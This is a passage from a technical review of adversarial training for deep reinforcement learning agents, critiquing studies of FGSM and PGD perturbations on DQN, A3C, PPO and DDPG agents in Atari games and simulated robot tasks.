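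Old perturbations probably keep some of their effect, because perturbations often transfer between separately trained agents, and two versions of one network should usually have more in common than two such agents. The effect fades faster when the weights are changing quickly, which is another reason to begin attacks late in training.

A smaller replay memory would keep the perturbations more recent, but its batches would contain more near-identical frames, which replay memory is meant to prevent. Alternatively, the program can store true observations and perturb each batch after sampling it, as methods with a robustness penalty can do. Outdated perturbations are much less of a problem for PPO because it discards each batch after a few passes.

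### Bias in the target

The next observation matters because DQN computes its target from it. If the memory contains ŝ′, the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\hat{s}',a';\theta^-)$$

Suppose that on the true next frame "down" is worth 0.70 and "up" is worth −0.80. The attack changes the network's estimates to 0.20 for "down" and 0.25 for "up", so the agent goes up. With an immediate reward of 0 and no discounting, the target from the true frame would have been 0.70, which is correct if no more attacks occur. The target from the perturbed frame is 0.25, even though the agent is about to take an action worth −0.80.

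Zhang and colleagues derive the Bellman equation for a fixed policy π under a fixed adversary ν:

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid \nu(s'))\, \tilde{Q}(s',a') \Big]$$

The agent chooses its next action from the perturbed observation, but the value of that action depends on the true state. Applied to DQN, this suggests the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(\hat{s}',a')\big)$$

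which gives −0.80 in the example, if Q is accurate and no attack follows after that. A program can compute this target only if it has both versions of the next observation. The usual formula applied to the perturbed frame gives 0.25, which is too low for an agent that won't face further attacks and too high for one that will.

The error also spreads to earlier frames, because the network's estimate for one frame is used in the target for the frame before it. But if the network learns to give ŝ′ the same Q-values as s′, the perturbed target equals the true one and the bias disappears. Training on perturbed observations can therefore eventually remove the bias, unless the bias first ruins the estimates that training depends on.

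### Behzadan and Hsu's condition

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, try to determine through formal analysis how much perturbed experience DQN can tolerate. Their attacker perturbs each observation with probability p, and every perturbation changes the agent's action.

They consider an observation s that can enter the memory in two ways. It may be the true state, or the attacker may have produced it by perturbing some other state u. The network receives the same input and chooses the same action in both cases, but the game continues from s in one and from u in the other. Let P_nom(s) be the probability that a draw from the memory gives an unattacked transition that begins with s, and P_att(s) the probability that it gives an attacked one. In slightly simplified notation, their expected temporal-difference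 error is

$$P_{\text{att}}(s)\,[r_u + \gamma V(u')] + P_{\text{nom}}(s)\,[r_s + \gamma V(s')] - V(s)$$

where u′ and s′ are the states that follow u and s, r_u and r_s are the corresponding rewards, and V is the current estimate of a state's value. The first term biases the estimate for s towards the consequences of being in u.

For the effect of this bias to shrink during training, Behzadan and Hsu require the probability of drawing an unattacked transition from s to increase from one iteration to the next. They then assume uniform draws from memory and an attacker who is satisfied with any wrong action, not necessarily the worst. Under these assumptions, they reduce the requirement to

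$$P_{\text{nom}}(s) > p \quad \text{for every } s$$

and interpret this as p < 0.5.

They don't show how the first requirement leads to the second, and it is hard to see how it could. If p stays constant, the unattacked share of the memory eventually settles at about 1 − p and stops increasing, whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. The inequality instead compares the unattacked share with the attack share. It gives p < 0.5 only if P_nom(s) means the unattacked share among transitions that begin with s, because the chance of drawing one particular observation from a large memory is close to zero. Rewards and Q-values also drop out of the derivation, so the limit on p is the same for a perturbation that lowers the target by 0.01 as for one that lowers it by 10.

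Assuming that every attack succeeds simplifies the mathematics but ignores the aim of adversarial training, which is to teach the agent to resist attacks. An agent that could never resist an attack could improve its play only on unattacked steps. The assumption of uniform draws also doesn't match the experimental settings, because the parameter tables list prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often.

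### The CartPole test

Behzadan and Hsu tested the condition on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. It earns +1 for every step until the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart goes too far to one side, or the episode reaches 500 steps. They first trained a DQN agent until it played optimally, then attacked it at p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.0 while it continued to learn. The replay memory held 50,000 transitions.

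When the attack share was 0.2 or 0.4, the agent's performance recovered fairly quickly. At 0.8 and 1.0, it had not recovered by the end of the experiment. Behzadan and Munir had tried the same four shares on Atari games and also found recovery at the two lower shares but not at the two higher ones.

No values of p between 0.4 and 0.8 were tested, so the results are consistent with a limit of p < 0.5 but don't support it over any other limit in that range.

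The curves for 0.8 and 1.0 both show an early peak, which Behzadan and Hsu attribute to unperturbed transitions still in the memory. The peak disappears about 50,000 steps after the attack begins, when new transitions have replaced all the old ones. If the memory was full when the attack began, perturbed transitions would make up 16% of it after 10,000 steps at p = 0.8 and pass one half after about 31,000. Because the share of steps attacked stays constant throughout, the changing contents of the memory can explain why performance first rises and then falls better than the attacks alone can.

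Performance during training is hard to interpret because p affects both the data the agent learns from and the conditions under which it is scored. At p = 0.8, attacked steps make up most of the replay memory and most of the steps that count towards the score. A low score may therefore reflect what the agent has learned, the attacks it is facing, or both. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping p fixed and varying the mix of perturbed and unperturbed transitions in each training batch.

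Behzadan and Hsu also distinguish between an attacker who wants the agent to take any wrong action and one who wants it to take the worst action. CartPole has only two actions, so the wrong action is always the worst one, and the test can't show whether the distinction matters.

### Why the threshold depends on the values

A simple example shows how perturbed transitions can change a decision. Suppose the best action in some state has a target of 10 when the next observation is true and 4.6 when it is perturbed. A rival action is worth 7, and the attack doesn't affect its targets. A network that minimises squared error moves towards the average target, so if a share p of the transitions for the best action have the perturbed target, its estimate approaches

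$$10(1-p) + 4.6p = 10 - 5.4p$$

At p = 0.2 this is 8.92, and the agent still prefers the best action. At p = 0.8 it is 5.68, and the agent prefers the rival. The preference changes where 10 − 5.4p = 7, at p ≈ 0.56. In general, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{\text{clean target} - \text{rival value}}{\text{clean target} - \text{perturbed target}}$$

If the rival action were worth 9, an attack share of about 0.19 would change the decision. If it were worth 5, the share would have to exceed 0.92, and if it were worth less than 4.6, no share would be enough. The threshold is one half only if the rival's value lies midway between the two targets. In a real task, the gap between action values varies by state, so a rising attack share would probably change close decisions first and obvious ones later, or never. The attack would normally affect the rival's targets too, and if both actions lost the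 same amount, the agent's preference would not change.

The form of the loss also matters. Many DQN programs, including *train.py*, offer the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error but limits the influence of large ones. With the standard version, which becomes linear at an error of 1, the estimate in the example would settle at about 9.75 for p = 0.2, 9.33 for p = 0.4 and 4.85 for p = 0.8. The estimate stays close to whichever target is more common, so the preference changes at p = 0.5, as it would for any rival worth between 5.6 and 9. This is a better argument for a limit of one half than Behzadan and Hsu's, but it applies only where the two targets are far apart.

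Prioritised replay can also make the share of perturbed data that influences learning differ considerably from the attack share during rollouts. At p = 0.2 and an estimate of 8.92, transitions with the clean target have an error of 1.08 and those with the perturbed target an error of 4.32. If the program drew transitions in proportion to their errors, perturbed targets would fill half of each batch despite being only a fifth of the stored data. Prioritised replay usually compensates by giving high-error transitions less weight in the loss, but the correction may be only partial.

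### Adversarially guided exploration

Behzadan and Hsu propose adversarially guided exploration (AGE) as a more efficient alternative to attacking every state with the same probability, since mistakes cost more in some states than in others. Ordinary DQN chooses uniformly among the actions when it explores. AGE gives more probability to actions with low Q-values:

$$\zeta(s,a) = \frac{\exp\big([\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)]/\tau\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big([\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,b)]/\tau\big)}$$

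The difference in the numerator is the agent's estimate of the loss from taking action a instead of the best one. The temperature τ controls how strongly this loss affects the choice. Behzadan and Hsu write τ as ε because they use the decaying exploration rate for it. The maximum is the same for every action, so it cancels, leaving the softmax of the negative Q-values.

With Q-values of 0.70 for "down", 0.66 for "stay" and −0.80 for "up", a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 15%, 16% and 69%. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent chooses "up" almost every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the agent favour the worst action, whereas in ordinary softmax exploration it makes the agent favour the best. The share of exploratory steps must also fall during training, or the agent would keep choosing bad actions even late in training. When the Q-values are nearly equal, the rule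 is close to a uniform choice, so it concentrates on bad actions only in states where their Q-values are much lower than the others.

AGE chooses bad actions directly, without computing perturbations. Its transitions resemble those from an attack where replay memory holds the true observation and the action the attack caused. Because AGE doesn't use the perturbation budget, it may spend time on mistakes that no small perturbation could induce. The network also isn't trained on perturbed inputs. This is puzzling, since Behzadan and Hsu themselves explain the benefit of adversarial examples as a form of data augmentation, in which altered inputs help the network generalise better.

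The evidence for AGE comes only from CartPole. The AGE agent trained successfully, and its progress was more stable than that of an agent using ordinary random exploration. Behzadan and Hsu then trained a DQN adversary that received a penalty of 1 for each perturbation. The adversary reduced the AGE agent's reward less than the ordinary agent's, and used more perturbations against it in the same number of training iterations. It had not converged after 100,000 iterations against the AGE agent, but converged after about 90,000 against the ordinary agent.

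If an adversary has not finished learning, the agent may be robust, or the adversary may need more training. Behzadan and Hsu don't test the AGE agent against FGSM or PGD. They report that AGE needed far fewer samples than adversarial training did in its best case, but the adversarially trained agent was recovering under attack, while the AGE agent was learning to balance the pole with no attack. The comparison shows how quickly each agent reached a high score, but not how much experience each would need to become equally robust.

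## Results on Atari games

In 2017, Kos and Song found that an agent retrained on perturbed Pong frames could resist FGSM, and Behzadan and Munir reported similar results for DQN on two games. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested adversarially trained DQN agents against PGD, a stronger attack, and found almost no protection. The agents in these studies also differed in their algorithms and training, so the stronger attack is only one possible explanation.

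### Retraining an A3C agent on Pong

Kos and Song first trained an A3C agent on Pong until it had achieved the best possible reward for a number of episodes. They then continued its training while perturbing every frame, either with random noise or with FGSM. Once the agent played well again, they froze its weights and tested it under FGSM. They plotted six combinations:

| Perturbation during retraining | FGSM budget in the test |
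|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, 0.001 | 0.005 |
| FGSM, 0.005 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, 0.005 | 0.001 |

The agent could resist FGSM after either kind of retraining, provided that the perturbations were large enough. It also resisted FGSM at budgets well above and below the one used in retraining. Resistance to smaller budgets was not guaranteed, because FGSM moves pixels by the full budget, so an agent retrained at 0.005 had not trained on perturbations of 0.001.

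The noise was 10 to 50 times larger than the FGSM budget in the corresponding test, and Kos and Song suggest that retraining with FGSM may be more effective. They call the results preliminary and give reward curves but no table of scores, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

Retraining did not smooth out the agent's decisions. In a plot of the agent's actions around a single Pong frame, the regions where the action stayed the same looked even more fragmented after retraining with either noise or FGSM, whereas smoother decisions should have produced larger regions. Pong has six action codes but only three distinct effects (up, down and no movement), and merging codes with the same effect did not remove the fragmentation.

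Some of the differences between neighbouring points may be an artefact of how the plot was made. A3C samples its actions from the probabilities that the network outputs, and each point shows the most common of seven samples. Where two actions are about equally likely, neighbouring points can differ by chance.

The plot also covers a small area, extending a distance of 0.075 from the original frame in the FGSM direction. The frames have 42 by 42 pixels, so FGSM with budget ε moves a frame by a distance of 42ε, and the edge of the plot corresponds to a budget of about 0.0018. The retrained agents withstood larger budgets during play. An agent can apparently keep a good score even if its action changes many times close to the original frame, perhaps because most of those changes do little harm at that point in the rally.

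Kos and Song warn that other attacks might still defeat the retrained agent, particularly those that solve an optimisation problem for each frame. They add that such attacks are often too slow to use while the agent is playing. This matters if the attacker has to keep up with a live game, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how badly the agent could fail.

Some A3C agents resist small perturbations without any adversarial training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that an undefended A3C agent still scored a perfect 21 on Pong under 10-step PGD at 3/255, although it fell to −17.85 at 5/255. An undefended DQN agent scored −21 at only 1/255. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the max-pooling layers in their A3C network, which damp many small changes to the input, and to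 the greater randomness of A3C's training. By contrast, FGSM defeated Kos and Song's original agent at budgets well below 3/255. A retrained agent's reward under attack is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training helped, unless it is compared with the same agent's reward under attack before retraining.

### DQN on Breakout and Pong

Behzadan and Munir attacked trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong with FGSM at a budget of 0.004, about one brightness step, while the agents continued to learn. When the attack perturbed 20% or 40% of observations, the reward fell almost steadily to a minimum and then climbed back towards its earlier level. At 80% and 100%, the reward had not recovered by the end of the experiment.

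The failure at p = 1 contrasts with Kos and Song's result, because their A3C agent relearned the game while every frame was under attack. One possible reason is that A3C has no replay memory and so doesn't train on outdated perturbations. A3C also estimates the advantage of an action from several steps of actual reward. In the form that Oikarinen and colleagues give, the estimate over n steps is

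$$\hat{A}_t = \big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1}\big] + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$$

The rewards stay accurate under attack, and perturbed frames affect only the two values of V. Standard DQN uses one actual reward and takes the rest of its target from its own estimate for the next frame, so perturbing that frame can distort the target more. The two experiments also differed in their networks, frame sizes and budgets, so they don't show which of these differences mattered.

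When Behzadan and Munir tested the trained agents without an attack, those trained at p = 0.2 or 0.4 played almost as well as the original agent, while those trained at 0.8 or 1 played far worse. When FGSM perturbed every frame, the adversarially trained agents did better than agents never trained under attack. This test was harder than training for the p = 0.2 and 0.4 agents because every frame was attacked, but it was otherwise easy because it used the same attack and budget as training.

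The study also compared two ways of exploring. One was DQN's usual random exploration, known as ε-greedy (this ε has nothing to do with the perturbation budget). The alternative, NoisyNet, adds noise to the network instead. Each weight in its final layers has the form

$$w = \mu + \sigma \xi$$

where training adjusts μ and σ, and ξ is random noise that the program redraws repeatedly. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, but the noise changes which action that is.

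At p = 0.2 and 0.4, the ε-greedy agents' rewards fell less, while the NoisyNet agents reached their minimum and began to recover in fewer iterations. In the tests after training, the ε-greedy agents did better under attack in every case. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the ε-greedy agents' slower recovery exposed them to more perturbed frames, which taught them to handle a wider variety. They call this a hypothesis that needs further work. If "every case" includes the agents that never trained under attack, longer exposure can't be the whole explanation, because those agents had no exposure.

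Behzadan and Munir present their results only as curves and report no repeated training runs. The gap between agents that recovered and agents that did not is large and appears in both games and with both exploration methods, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller differences between ε-greedy and NoisyNet are less certain, since two runs of the same method might also differ.

### A stronger test on four games

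Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents on Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, with half of the frames under attack. They tested the agents with 10-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. The table compares these agents with undefended DQN agents.

| Game | Undefended: natural reward | Undefended: attack reward | Adversarially trained: natural reward | Adversarially trained: attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
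| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56.4 | 1,126 | 9.4 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 22,944 | 14 |

The undefended RoadRunner scores come from a retest by Oikarinen and colleagues over 20 episodes. The other scores are averages over 50 episodes.

Adversarial training gave no measurable protection on Pong or Freeway, where the adversarially trained and undefended agents both got the lowest possible score under attack. On BankHeist, the adversarially trained agent did worse than the undefended one. On RoadRunner it did slightly better, but its 14 points were less than 0.1% of its score without an attack. Adversarial training also reduced natural reward by 14% on BankHeist, 25% on Freeway and 47% on RoadRunner. On Pong, the agent went from winning every point to winning by about 10 points on average.

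Pong and Freeway scores can't go any lower, so the test may miss smaller benefits of adversarial training. For example, an adversarially trained agent might have withstood an attack with half the budget that would have defeated an undefended agent. Zhang and colleagues' table gives results for only one budget.

Later tests support the scores of the undefended agents. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) reports attack rewards of 54 on BankHeist and 0 on RoadRunner at the same budget, averaged over 1,000 episodes. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports 0 on both Freeway and RoadRunner. The scores of the adversarially trained agents have less support. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the same attack rewards and standard deviations, so its figures are almost certainly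 copied rather than measured in a second experiment.

### How good was the adversarially trained baseline?

According to the appendix to their paper, Zhang and colleagues trained each undefended agent for 6 million frames, whereas they note that most DQN papers train for 20 million. The networks received single frames instead of stacks of four. Replay memory held 200,000 transitions, and they clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 during training. On BankHeist, training did not reliably converge within 6 million frames at the usual learning rate, so they lowered the rate from 0.0000625 to 0.00001.

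The appendix does not include separate settings for the adversarially trained agents or the point at which their attacks began. The agents with a robustness penalty, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as the better method, trained for 1.5 million frames without the penalty, then for 4 million while the budget rose gradually from zero, and finally for 500,000 at the full budget. If the adversarially trained agents faced the full budget from the first frame, their task was much harder, and some of the gap between the methods may come from the schedule.

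The natural score of 10.1 on Pong suggests that learning itself went wrong. Behzadan and Munir's agents kept nearly all of their natural reward at p = 0.4, which is only slightly below the attack share of 0.5 used here, but they could already play when the attacks began. An agent that has to learn Pong in 6 million frames, half of them under attack, may not have finished learning.

If the baseline used Zhang and colleagues' released code, its network also never trained on a perturbed frame, which would make its failure under PGD much less surprising.

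Another weakness is that the Atari scores apparently come from only one agent per game. The standard deviations describe how much that agent's score varied between episodes, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 11 agents per method for their main PPO and DDPG comparisons on simulated robots because results varied between runs. On BankHeist, the difference between 56.4 and 9.4 is too large to be chance variation between episodes, but it could easily be a difference between two training runs.

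The choice of games may also matter. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers picked these four because they are easy for Q-learning agents. The three studies used only these four games and Breakout, and Kos and Song tested only Pong. By 2015, researchers had tested DQN on 49 games, including these five.

### Comparing the two Pong scores

Zhang and colleagues describe Behzadan and Munir's result on Pong as an improvement from −21 to −5 under attack. An agent that scores −5 still loses, for example by 21 points to 16, but this is a large gain over losing every point. Zhang and colleagues' own adversarially trained agent scored −21. The perturbation budgets were almost identical, at 0.004 and 1/255 (about 0.0039), but Behzadan and Munir used one-step FGSM attacks, while Zhang and colleagues used 10-step PGD.

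The two scores come from different agents, so they are weak evidence that training against FGSM fails to protect an agent from PGD. Zhang and colleagues' agent saw single frames, had a different attack share and scored only 10.1 without an attack. Behzadan and Munir's agents learned from stacks of four frames, could already play well before the attacks began, and kept most of their natural reward if they recovered. An agent that plays badly to begin with might also score −21 under FGSM.

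The same agent can score very differently under different attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* reports results for undefended DQN under PGD and under MinBest, an attack that lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action. With a budget of 1/255, the RoadRunner agent averaged 14,962 points under MinBest, about one-third of its score without an attack, and 0 under PGD. On BankHeist, the agent scored 210 under MinBest and 54 under PGD. Testing only with MinBest would have overstated the RoadRunner agent's robustness to attacks with the same budget.

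Explaining the two Pong scores would require testing both adversarially trained agents against both FGSM and PGD. If Behzadan and Munir's agent fell from −5 to −21 under PGD, the attack would account for the gap. If Zhang and colleagues' agent also scored −21 under FGSM, the training would be the more likely cause. *RoAd-RL* (2026) describes a software library that makes such tests easier to run. It includes FGSM and PGD attacks for DQN agents and lets users switch attacks without changing the rest of the evaluation.

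Until then, the score of −5 can be taken as evidence of partial resistance to FGSM, but not of resistance to PGD. The score of −21 shows that one version of adversarial training failed against PGD, but other versions might not.

### Adversarial training with both versions of the frame

A later experiment on the same four games suggests that the training procedure matters a great deal. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, started from DQN agents that could already play and trained them for another 4.5 million frames with adversarial perturbations. Their method changes the loss, so it goes beyond perturbed-rollout training. For a transition with action a, target y and perturbation δ, the loss is

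$$\kappa\,[y - Q(s,a)]^2 + (1-\kappa)\Big\{[y - Q(s+\delta,a)]^2 + \sum_{b \neq a}[Q(s,b) - Q(s+\delta,b)]^2\Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary DQN loss on the true frame. Inside the braces, the first part trains the network to reach the same target from the perturbed frame, and the sum keeps the Q-values of the other actions close to their values on the true frame. The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, so the agent begins with the ordinary loss and the terms for perturbed frames gradually gain weight. The target comes from the true next frame because a perturbed one would introduce bias.

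To find δ, Wu and Vorobeychik look for a perturbation that leads the agent to an action with a low Q-value, computed by the target network on the true frame. They use a single FGSM step from a random starting point within the budget, which takes much less computation than PGD. The program stores δ in replay memory with the transition and can reuse it in later batches. To keep the stored perturbations from becoming too old, they reduce the memory to 50,000 transitions, from 200,000 in the code they built on.

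Wu and Vorobeychik's agents lost much less natural reward than Zhang and colleagues' did. Without attacks, they scored 20.8 on Pong, 32.4 on Freeway, 1,271 on BankHeist and 39,890 on RoadRunner. The RoadRunner agent still scored 20,160 under attack at a budget of 5/255, whereas Zhang and colleagues' agent had scored 14 at 1/255. The test was also tougher, because Wu and Vorobeychik ran four attacks, including 30-step PGD, and reported the lowest score.

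The better result could come from the new loss, the fresher perturbations, starting with a trained agent, or all three, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. But it does show that a DQN agent can learn more from adversarial perturbations than Zhang and colleagues' baseline suggests.

However, the protection was uneven. On BankHeist the score fell to 129 at 5/255, about a tenth of the natural reward, and on Freeway it was 0 at 10/255, the smallest budget in the main results. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore tried increasing the budget in stages. A simple curriculum raises the budget by 1/255 at each stage and continues from the previous stage's agent. Their bootstrapped curriculum can train several agents at each stage and continues from the best one. The table shows the lowest reward across the four attacks.

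| Game | Budget | Undefended | Single budget | Simple curriculum | Bootstrapped curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20/255 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 10/255 | 0 | 0 | 22.0 | 28.8 |
| BankHeist | 5/255 | 0 | 129 | 245 | 1,144 |
| BankHeist | 10/255 | 0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 989 |
| RoadRunner | 5/255 | 0 | 20,160 | 37,745 | 31,305 |
| RoadRunner | 10/255 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11,405 |

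The first three methods failed on Pong at a perturbation budget of 20/255, while the bootstrapped agent won every point. But it was not always the best at smaller budgets, and the simple curriculum beat it on RoadRunner at 5/255.

The comparison somewhat favours the bootstrapped curriculum. It started from agents that had already trained with a robustness penalty and could resist budgets up to 3/255, whereas the single-budget and simple-curriculum agents started from ordinary DQN. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the penalty. But Wu and Vorobeychik also helped the weaker methods somewhat by reporting the best of several training budgets for the single-budget agents and the best agent from any stage of the simple curriculum.

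The bootstrapped curriculum also requires a lot of training. Going from 3/255 to 25/255 in steps of 1/255 takes 22 stages, or 99 million frames, even with one run per stage. Wu and Vorobeychik shorten it in one version by skipping budgets that the current agent already resists. On Pong, this version still scored 20.9 at 25/255.

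## Continuous control: perturbed rollouts in PPO and DDPG

A simulated robot gives an attacker fewer inputs to alter than a video game does. Hopper has 11 sensor readings and Walker2d has 17, compared with 28,224 values in an Atari observation, so the effects of tiny changes add up to less, and researchers allow larger changes. Zhang and colleagues normalise each reading and allow changes of up to 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.2 for Ant and 1.5 for Reacher, an arm that has to bring its tip to a target. For DDPG the unit is one standard deviation of the reading, so on Reacher the attacker can make an average reading look unusual.

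Results on robots seem to conflict. Two studies from 2017 found that adversarially trained agents coped better when the robot or its surroundings changed. Zhang and colleagues found that such agents were usually no better at resisting attacks on their observations, and some never learned to walk. The way each algorithm learns from a perturbed rollout may partly explain the conflict.

### How PPO learns from a perturbed rollout

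In Zhang and colleagues' setup, PPO collects 2,048 steps, trains on them for ten epochs in minibatches of 64, then discards them. Each round has 320 gradient updates, so no perturbation is more than 320 updates old.

PPO is stricter than DQN about which observation the program keeps. Its update depends on the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, and both have to come from the observation that the agent acted on:

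$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid \hat{s}_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid \hat{s}_t)}$$

Suppose a policy controls one joint and draws the force from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is 0 on the true reading s and 0.5 on the perturbed reading ŝ, and the robot applies a force of 0.5. If the program records the old probability on ŝ but computes the new one on s, the ratio is 0.61 instead of 1 before any training, which is already below PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8. If the action turned out badly, PPO clips the ratio as if training had already made the action less likely, and the sample contributes no gradient. For a robot with six joints, all shifted by the same amount, the ratio would start at about 0.05.

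Using s in both places is a less visible mistake, because the ratio then starts at 1 as it should. For a Gaussian policy, each action pushes the mean in proportion to

$$\frac{a - \mu(s)}{\sigma^2}\,\hat{A}$$

When the agent draws its actions from the policy at s, the difference a − μ(s) averages zero, so an error that raises every advantage by the same amount has no effect on average. Under attack, the difference averages 0.5 in the example, and the same error pushes the policy towards the action the attack caused.

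An attack that lowers V(ŝ) can inflate the advantage, which is roughly the return minus the value estimate. If the attack lowers the estimate from 100 to 90 and the program uses the lower figure, any action taken on that step looks 10 points better than it was. This only makes the updates noisier if the probability ratio uses ŝ, but if it uses s, the agent learns to imitate its own mistakes. The error shrinks if the program also trains V on perturbed readings, since V then learns to predict the returns that actually follow them.

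### How DDPG learns from a perturbed rollout

Like DQN, DDPG can learn from an action whatever the reason for it. Its actor learns from the critic instead of from the stored actions and rewards. If the replay memory holds both versions of an observation, the natural update for the actor is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_a Q(s_i,a)\Big|_{a=\mu(\hat{s}_i)} \nabla_\theta\, \mu(\hat{s}_i)$$

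The critic evaluates the action at the true state, and the actor learns to choose a better action from the perturbed readings.

An attack has no effect while a DQN agent explores, but DDPG explores by adding random noise to the actor's chosen action, so an attack can influence every step it perturbs.

The critic can also guide the attack with little extra computation, since training produces it anyway. Early in training, the critic's estimates are close to arbitrary, so the attack is probably not much more harmful than random noise. The attack becomes more harmful as the critic improves, which gives the agent a mild form of gradual training even if the perturbation budget never changes.

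### Adversarially robust policy learning

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, perturbed the rollouts of TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, on four tasks: Inverted Pendulum, Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker. They distinguish three places where a disturbance can enter. With m for physical quantities such as mass and friction, and o for the observation,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; m) + \nu, \qquad o_t = g(s_t) + \omega$$

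Observation noise ω changes only the readings. Process noise ν moves the robot, and the agent sees the new position correctly. Dynamics noise changes m, for example by making a leg heavier.

For all three, the attack perturbs the observation along the gradient of the squared length of the policy's mean action. This is meant to make the robot push harder, on the assumption that large forces tend to destabilise it, and it requires no critic. The perturbation is proportional to the gradient rather than to its sign, because sensor readings measure different physical quantities and a step of equal size in each would make little sense.

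Mandlekar and colleagues applied a perturbation at each step with probability φ. Over a run of 2,000 iterations, they raised φ every 200 iterations, from 0 to 0.1 for process noise and from 0 to 0.5 for dynamics noise. They report that their policies needed this gradual increase to converge.

On Inverted Pendulum, ordinary TRPO agents were very sensitive to process noise. Agents trained on adversarial process noise did best at the perturbation frequencies they had trained on, but agents trained on random noise of similar size did better at higher frequencies. Under random process noise, however, the adversarially trained agent held up at every frequency, while the randomly trained one got worse.

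Adversarial perturbations had much less of an advantage for dynamics noise. On Walker, both kinds of training made the agent robust at all frequencies. When mass and friction varied, both kinds of agent also did much better than ordinary ones. The adversarially trained agents tended to score somewhat higher, but Mandlekar and colleagues say it isn't clear that the adversarial part helped substantially. Most of the gain may come from varied training.

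In the dynamics experiments, the method adds mass and friction to the state that the policy receives so that it can compute gradients with respect to them. This makes the task easier than it would be for an agent that did not know these values, and Mandlekar and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot usually would not know them.

Mandlekar and colleagues also tried to explain why the training works. In simple linear systems, a controller that needs little force to stay stable can tolerate larger changes in the system, so they expected robust agents to use less force. On Inverted Pendulum, the average squared force fell from 1.41 for the ordinary agent to 0.015 for the adversarially trained one, and on Walker it fell from 15.2 to 8.7. But it rose slightly on Half-Cheetah, from 5.6 to 5.9, and more than doubled on Hopper, from 2.2 to 4.6, so lower force can't be the whole explanation.

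Because results varied so much between runs, Mandlekar and colleagues trained 15 agents of each type and reported scores for the one with the best learning curve. If a training method worked in only one run out of five, the chance of at least one success in 15 runs would still be about 96%, so the best agent's score is a poor guide to what a developer should expect from a single run. They selected ordinary agents the same way, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the method more reliable.

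None of these experiments tests robustness to perturbed observations. Mandlekar and colleagues describe observation noise as part of the method and list resistance to changed observations among their contributions, but they omitted those results for lack of space.

### Retraining under attack, then changing the physics

Pattanaik and colleagues did perturb observations during training, but they too judged the agents by how well they handled changed physics. They retrained double DQN agents on CartPole and Mountain Car, and DDPG agents on Hopper and Half-Cheetah. The perturbation budget was 0.03 for Hopper and 0.05 for Half-Cheetah, with observations scaled to between 0 and 1. They then tested the agents, which had trained only on the default physics, with different pole lengths and cart masses in CartPole, different engine power in Mountain Car, and different physical parameters, such as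 mass and friction, for the robots.

Each score was an average over 100 episodes per setting, with four random seeds. Retrained agents did better than ordinary agents on all four tasks across a wide range of settings. Both groups had the same total number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the difference.

In Mountain Car, the agent loses a point for every step until the car reaches the top of the hill, up to 500 steps. Retraining helped when the engine was only just strong enough and the agent had to use it well. No policy can succeed if the engine is far too weak, and almost any policy can if it is very strong.

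Pattanaik and colleagues justify their approach with an idea from robust control. Suppose the physics is uncertain and T is one possible version of it. Instead of maximising the average return over all versions, a cautious developer maximises the average over the worst ones:

$$\eta_{RC}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[\eta(\pi,T) \,\big|\, \mathbb{P}(\eta(\pi,T) \le \beta) = \alpha\big]$$

Here η(π, T) is the expected return of policy π under physics T, and β is the return below which a share α of the versions fall. At α = 0.1, only the worst tenth of versions count. Other methods find bad cases by changing the simulator, while Pattanaik and colleagues produce them by fooling the agent into bad actions. They suggest that the size of the attack plays the role of α, but leave the theoretical link between attacks and changed physics to future work. That link is not obvious, because an attack changes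 the robot's actions but not physical properties such as its weight.

The experiment also lacks a control group retrained on random perturbations. Mandlekar and colleagues included one, and under changed physics it did nearly as well as the adversarially trained group. Retrained agents scored higher even at the default settings, so some of the improvement may be better learning in general rather than robustness. The two are hard to separate because the results appear as colour maps without a table of scores.

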